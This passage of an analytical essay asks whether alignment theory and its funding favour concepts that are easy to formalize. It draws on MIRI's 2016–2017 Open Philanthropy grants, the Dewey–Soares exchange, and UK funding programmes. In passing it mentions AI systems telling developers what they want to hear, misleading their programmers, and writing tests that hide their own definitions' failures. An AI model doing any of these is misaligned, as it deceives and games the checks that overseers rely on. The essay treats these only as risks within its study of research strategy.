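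He puts the formalization of alignment concepts in this last group, even though formal methods are one of his two main reasons for trusting other work. This makes sense because checking a proof doesn't show whether its definitions were well chosen. Evaluation matters because developers can train a system on whatever they can score, and can see whether it is improving. Where they can't score its answers, the system may learn to tell them what they want to hear, or they may have no idea what to think of the answers.

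The main reason to expect AI to concentrate research on tractable problems is that systems will tend to become good at proving theorems sooner than at judging definitions, and theorists will use them for what they do well. A theorist with such a system could prove a hundred more theorems about shutdown in the time it once took to prove one, without establishing whether an agent should report a broken shutdown switch. This would look like rapid progress on corrigibility to anyone who didn't notice that the theorems all shared the same definition.

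But making proofs easier to produce can also make definitions easier to test. Wentworth judges a definition by whether it implies the other properties people expect of the concept. Checking this used to take months for each candidate. If it takes a day, a theorist can try fifty definitions of manipulation, see what each one implies and discard those with absurd consequences. Theorists can also stop choosing definitions because they make proofs simple, a habit that has probably been one of the main causes of substitution.

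AI systems could also help by proposing counterexamples. People who can't define manipulation can still recognize a counterexample to a definition of it, such as a doctor who tricks a patient into taking a necessary medicine, and recognizing such a case is much easier than inventing one. If a system proposed a thousand cases for each definition, people could do part of the conceptual research by checking them. This works only where people agree about the cases. Letting one system write both the definition and the tests would be unwise, because it could leave out the cases its definition gets wrong.

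Carlsmith is moderately hopeful. In 2025 he already found AI systems better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and he notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. He recommends automating experimental research first. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate AI systems' work, such as having the systems criticize each other's arguments or examining their internal processes. People could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research. He doubts that major conceptual advances are needed to build a safe system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, but he expects that safely building far more capable systems will require some.

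This applies the defence of tractable work to a whole field, and it depends on the same kind of transfer. Researchers would have to develop evaluation methods on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions without any. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy, where there are no agreed answers to compare with. As an example of how the transfer could fail, he says that a large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if the job were split into small tasks and AI systems debated the issues in front of them. The plan could fail if methods that reliably caught bad experiments also approved bad definitions.

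Whether AI widens the search may depend less on how capable the systems are than on which problems people give them. Hoelzemann and colleagues expect AI trained on uneven records of past research to send scientists back to the same well-studied genes. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts structures for proteins in general, not only those scientists already found interesting. Theorists could do something similar by giving an AI system every concept on a fixed list, including those no one has managed to formalize, and asking for several definitions of each, along with the cases each definition gets wrong. That would once have taken more theorists than the field has. Most of the definitions would probably be bad, but the attempts would take little effort and would give the field its first record of the failures.

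## Effects on judgments of progress and on funding

Funders who take formal successes as a sign of general progress could misdirect money in two ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. They could give theory too large a share of the total, or they could give it a reasonable share but spend most of that on concepts that are easy to formalize. Suppose a funder has $100 million for alignment research. If it gives theorists $10 million, and $9 million of that pays for work on shutdown, theory as a whole isn't getting too much, but harder concepts such as manipulation may be getting too little. If it gives theorists $60 million and they divide it evenly between easy and hard concepts, theory may be getting too much even though nobody has favoured the easy concepts.

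Wentworth's model, in which funders keep paying researchers who have something to show, predicts a bias towards easy concepts within theory, but not a bias towards theory over experiments. If anything, experimenters should find it easier than theorists to stay funded, because experiments usually produce visible results sooner.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, explained its 2016 grant to MIRI at unusual length because it and others had found MIRI's research hard to assess. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

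Logical uncertainty accounts for only two of the fourteen technical problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda, but for four of the five results. None of the five concerned error tolerance or the specification of values. A funder that asks for a group's best recent work will see the problems on which the group is making progress and learn little about the others.

This selection may have explanations other than tractability. The funder had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisors, might have helped write. The newer staff may have joined MIRI to work on logical uncertainty.

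Four technical advisors helped assess both the research's relevance to AI risk and MIRI's progress. Eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) helped assess only the progress. This division was sensible because a professor can judge how hard a theorem was to prove without having an opinion about whether it matters for AI safety.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was the paper on systems that reason about their own computations, which was the only result not about logical uncertainty. In summarizing its advisors' discussion, the funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work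 was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, and thought it could defend any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. The grant wasn't larger mainly because of Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's formal results. It gave the grant mostly for other reasons. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail, and hoped the grant would bring more technical people into the field. It also doubted its own assessment, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

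### Reviewers whom nobody expected to be impressed

Before the reviews, MIRI told the funder that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the unfavourable reviews were only weak evidence about how much progress it had made.

Suppose a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of giving an unfavourable review if the researchers have made progress, and a 98 percent chance if they haven't. One unfavourable review then multiplies the odds of progress by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and nine independent ones multiply them by about 0.46. A favourable review is more informative. It multiplies the odds by five, because it has a 10 percent chance if there has been progress and a 2 percent chance if there hasn't. Nine unfavourable reviews and one favourable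 one therefore multiply the odds of progress by about 2.3.

A group that had achieved nothing would have good reason to make the same prediction, so the prediction isn't evidence of progress. But there are signs that the reviewers missed something. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and reported that reviewers considered two of the papers unimportant and their research directions unlikely to be productive. According to MIRI, those two papers had led directly to logical induction. The outside academics judged the papers without seeing that result, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. MIRI accepted that its explanations might have been weak, or that the papers alone might not have shown why their results mattered.

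This episode suggests that reviewers can undervalue a formalization while it is still in progress. Finished definitions have an advantage over unfinished ones even when both concern the same concept, and this advantage is presumably larger for concepts that take decades to define.

### The 2017 grant

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the first grant and close to the amount the funder had turned down in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. One was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom people in the field regarded as outstanding. The other was that it had since made several more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

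The funder's advisors were still, on balance, sceptical of MIRI's research, but the review made the funder more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The funder said it wouldn't generally offer a comparable grant to a lab for this reason alone. It also considered MIRI's distinctive views and history of work on the problem.

Logical induction is the clearest case in which formalizing a concept brought in money, and it was among the most tractable concepts on MIRI's agenda. Whether the funder drew the right conclusion depends on how it interpreted the review. The funder had previously struggled to judge the technical quality of MIRI's work, and logical induction was good evidence of that quality regardless of how MIRI had chosen the problem. It was much weaker evidence that MIRI would do as well on corrigibility or specifying values, which had less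 earlier mathematics to build on.

The funder seems to have treated the review mainly as evidence of quality, although the chance that the work is extremely valuable also depends on its relevance. The funder had previously failed to find a reviewer this enthusiastic. The more people a funder consults, the more likely one of them is to be impressed, so the favourable review is less informative on its own than when read with the unfavourable ones.

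The grant also does not show that money moved towards logical uncertainty in particular. It was for general support, mostly salaries, and MIRI could have spent all of it on the concepts that were hardest to formalize.

### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) gives the personal view of Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Highly reliable agent design is MIRI's name for its research on describing good reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Dewey estimated that if this research reached a high level of maturity and little other alignment research had been done, it would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI systems. Allowing for other research reduced his estimate to about 10 percent. He thought training systems to reason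 in ways people approve of was more promising and would leave less for MIRI's theory to contribute.

One of his main doubts was about application, because he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its problems. Solomonoff's ideal predictor and Hutter's AIXI were close to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have been applied to real systems. Two accomplished researchers did tell him that AIXI had inspired their work.

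Dewey also noted that few AI researchers strongly supported the research. He would have expected good basic science to win over more of them, even if its style was unfamiliar. Poor communication didn't seem to fully explain the lack of support, because other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility and value specification, had attracted much more interest. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on those topics, and his technical advisors had consistently found them more promising.

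Experts preferred error tolerance and learning people's values, the topics in the 2014 agenda with the weaker formal answers. If formal success had impressed them most, they should have preferred logical uncertainty. They may have seen the topics they chose as tractable in another way, because these were easier to connect with existing machine learning.

Dewey didn't always treat a lack of supporters as decisive. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, because the few philosophers he knew to have seriously evaluated the work thought well of it. He had no similar evidence for the rest of MIRI's theoretical work until the machine learning researcher's praise for logical induction provided some.

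The number of supporters also affected Dewey's view of funding because he expected most of the value of his organization's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk. Research that most AI researchers found uninteresting would do less to attract them, even if it was sound. This criterion can keep an unpopular topic unpopular, because the topic gets less money, produces fewer results and wins fewer supporters. Dewey partly offset this by giving credit to research for being neglected. He wanted to fund enough of this research to find out whether it was more important than it looked, and thought MIRI was about the right size for that.

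Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied below the post. He agreed with much of Dewey's summary of the case for the research, but didn't expect every small flaw in an AI system to cause a catastrophe. He worried about early design choices that look minor but are hard to reverse. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security problems decades later.

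Soares also explained that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty wasn't aimed at preventing a particular failure. Any system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with uncertainty about logic as well as facts, and he thought understanding how it does so would help with many problems at once. When Dewey asked for examples of failures that the research addressed, Soares named several, including systems that mislead their programmers, but said there usually wasn't a simple match between a research problem and a failure.

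That is a reasonable account of basic research, but it makes progress hard for a funder to judge. Anyone can see what is missing from a definition of shutdown that doesn't cover a broken switch. It's much less obvious what would count as an important omission from a theorem meant to contribute to a general understanding of reasoning.

Formalization can also make a proposal look worse than its rivals. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach to alignment seemed more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that his was easier to criticize usefully because it was more concrete, with definitions and some code. He contrasted it with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Christiano thought this idea had avoided similar criticism because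 it was vague. Funders could therefore be biased against formal work if they count known flaws, or towards it if they count theorems.

### Four arguments and four measures of progress

How much a formal result should impress a funder also depends on why the funder is paying for the research. Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for MIRI's programme. Three are based on the need for deconfusion, for a theory exact enough to build an agent, and for a theory that predicts any agent. These are usually part of a case that this research should come first and that alignment is hopeless without it. The fourth, incidental utility, is the more modest argument that the research has some value for safety, whether or not it is more important than other work.

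The last column of the table applies each argument to logical induction, a comparison that Rice and Manheim don't make.

| Argument | What the research has to produce | Main objections | What logical induction contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Something useful for safety | It may also speed up AI capabilities | Possibly enough by itself |
| Deconfusion | Much less confusion about reasoning and agency | Other research reduces confusion too; an imprecise theory may be too remote from real systems | Clear progress on one source of confusion |
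| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned agent | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory; real systems may be unable to use it | One part of a theory, in a form too slow to run |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts any agent | The same as for precise specification | Very little so far |

A funder and a researcher can agree on what logical induction achieved but disagree on how much progress it represents. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researchers who made the prediction argument, though some critics, possibly including Dewey, seem to have attributed it to them. Wentworth makes the argument, but he doesn't speak for MIRI. A researcher aiming for deconfusion will feel misjudged if a reviewer asks why the theory can't predict what a neural network will do.

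Most people in the debate agree that the field should pursue several approaches at once. This supports some funding for theory, but it doesn't settle how much, and it gives no reason to prefer one concept over another.

### Whether funding favours theory

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, argues in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) that Open Philanthropy neglected theory from the start. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. Ngo thinks it allocated the money according to prestige. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, as saying that he had once considered MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements the most important fact about it.

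Ngo now works on agent foundations, and admits that readers could see him as arguing for his own field. He also overstates parts of the case. He describes the first grant as largely a payment for taking part in the review, but the funder wrote that this was only one of its reasons and wouldn't have justified the full amount. He accuses Dewey of deferring to researchers who didn't yet take the risk seriously, but Dewey gave the most weight to his technical advisors, who he believed understood why alignment mattered. Even so, the grant amounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that theorems had greatly impressed the field's largest funder.

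Staff numbers show the same pattern. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that technical AI safety organizations had the equivalent of 620 full-time staff in September 2025. The three active groups in the agent foundations category had a total of eight staff, and the Alignment Research Center, the only group in a separate theory category, had four. Together, these four groups made up about 2 percent of the total. MIRI's ten-person technical team had closed in 2024.

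The categories are rough, and some theorists work at organizations in other categories. Adding everyone in the categories for multi-agent alignment, interdisciplinary research, value learning, provably safe AI and brain-like AI raises the share to only about 6 percent. The estimates also omit many university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organization. Theorists may be more common among them, but the estimates would have to omit a great many theorists for theory to be the larger part of the field.

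Nobody can calculate theory's exact share of funding from the published figures, because the programmes that fund it also fund other work. Two large ones are British. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with other governments, companies and charities, has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *Safeguarded AI*, run by the government research agency ARIA, has £59 million to spend over several years. At about $1.30 to the pound, the two total roughly $112 million.

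By comparison, the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the team. Even if every pound in both British programmes counted as funding for theory, their combined budgets would be smaller than one year of grants from this funder, which mainly supports other kinds of work. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months on its main call for proposals that year, which presented machine learning research as a way to understand and reduce the risk of misaligned systems. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* does include among its research areas a theoretical study of inductive biases, which are a network's tendencies to learn some of the solutions that fit its training rather than others.

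The evidence therefore weighs against a general bias towards theory, but it doesn't show that theory gets too little. The 2016 advisors doubted that MIRI's work would help if deep learning led to powerful AI soon, and Ngo accepts that those who expected existing methods to lead to powerful AI have been proved right. He still thinks funders should have supported a deeper science of agents, but someone who agrees with the advisors about the relevance of MIRI's work could think 2 percent is about right.

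### Which theory gets funded

A bias within theory would be harder to see in totals like these, so the selection criteria are a better place to look. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors consider whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. A feasible proposal has clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and an actionable one has "clear, tangible outputs". The programme normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones.

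These are ordinary, sensible rules for spending public money, but they favor some concepts over others. A theorist extending a known result about shutdown can promise a theorem in six months and a paper in nine, while someone investigating whether manipulation can be defined can't honestly promise a theorem. The requirement to innovate partly offsets this, because it counts against small extensions of existing models.

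The list of priorities may have a stronger effect. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* orders them from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. These established fields already have a great deal of usable mathematics. In one funded project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Recruiting researchers from such fields brings in new tools, but it still favours the parts of alignment that those tools fit.

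In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann explains that faster AI progress led ARIA's programme to move £18 million from adapting machine learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The programme's theoretical work is meant to produce languages in which people can describe systems such as power grids and prove that they meet safety requirements, and is not mainly an attempt to define concepts such as corrigibility or manipulation. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the budget for this theoretical work was up to £3.5 million in its first year.

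The programme openly selects for tractability as well as importance. It looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year and that extend what formal methods can do. It is starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and unusually good prospects. But it also funds ways for people to find hidden assumptions in a specification and cases it gets wrong, which proofs can't check, because Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications as machines take over more of the proving. Such funding would make substitution easier to catch.

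At Coefficient Giving, junior grantmakers assess a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability. Considering tractability alone would favour the easiest concepts, but considering neglectedness also gives some credit to concepts other researchers have avoided. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call also invited work on conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, which doesn't have to result in a theorem.

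Researchers can also drift towards convenient theory without encouragement from a funder. In a comment that Ngo reproduces, Rif Saurous describes working in a machine learning laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002. Its members couldn't reproduce Yann LeCun's neural network results, so they concentrated on convex methods, in which any search that keeps improving ends at the best solution. Those methods were easier to train and had better theory, and each advantage seemed to justify the other. Neural networks overtook them about ten years later. Saurous adds that the group sincerely believed its theory explained learning in brains, so convenience wasn't the only reason for the choice.

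This evidence makes it plausible that funders favor easily formalized concepts, but nobody has shown that they do. The 2017 grant is a single case, and selection criteria don't show how assessors apply them. UK AISI could test for this bias by asking outside experts to rate the importance of each of the 800 applications and how easy its main concept would be to formalize, without telling them which applications had succeeded. If applications about easily formalized concepts succeeded more often than equally important ones about concepts that are hard to formalize, that would show the bias. The comparison would still miss theorists who never applied because they had no results to promise.

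### What funders could ask applicants

A funder can't tell from a theorem whether the definition behind it is adequate, but an application can make this easier to judge. Applicants could state the worry that a definition should address and the features it has to keep. Someone proposing to prove that an agent is corrigible would then have to mention honesty and the repair of safety measures, or admit that the project covers only shutdown. Applicants could also submit their test cases.

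It would help if funders asked applicants why they chose the concept they want to formalize, and accepted "it was the easiest" as a good answer. Applicants could also describe one definition they tried and gave up. If a tenth of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had done this, UK AISI would have a list of 80 abandoned definitions. Applicants would be reluctant to admit failures if assessors marked them down for it, so the funder would have to keep these answers out of the scoring.

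Funders can pay for work on difficult concepts by milestone if the milestones don't assume success. A theorist trying to define manipulation could agree to deliver, after six months, the definitions she had tried and a counterexample to each. The funder would have a concrete result to pay for, and the next theorist wouldn't have to repeat the work. To prevent people from producing weak definitions just to refute them, the funder could ask a second theorist whether the attempts were serious.

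Applicants should also say which argument for theory their project depends on, because this affects who should review it. A project that aims to reduce confusion needs reviewers who can say whether they now understand the concept better, while one that aims for a theory people can use to build systems needs reviewers who know what real systems can compute.

For large grants, a funder could ask for a prediction like the one MIRI volunteered in 2016. Applicants would predict how reviewers would react in two years if the project were going well and if it were going badly. If the two predictions are the same, an ordinary review will be nearly useless, and the funder should arrange longer conversations with the researchers or find better-informed reviewers before committing the money.
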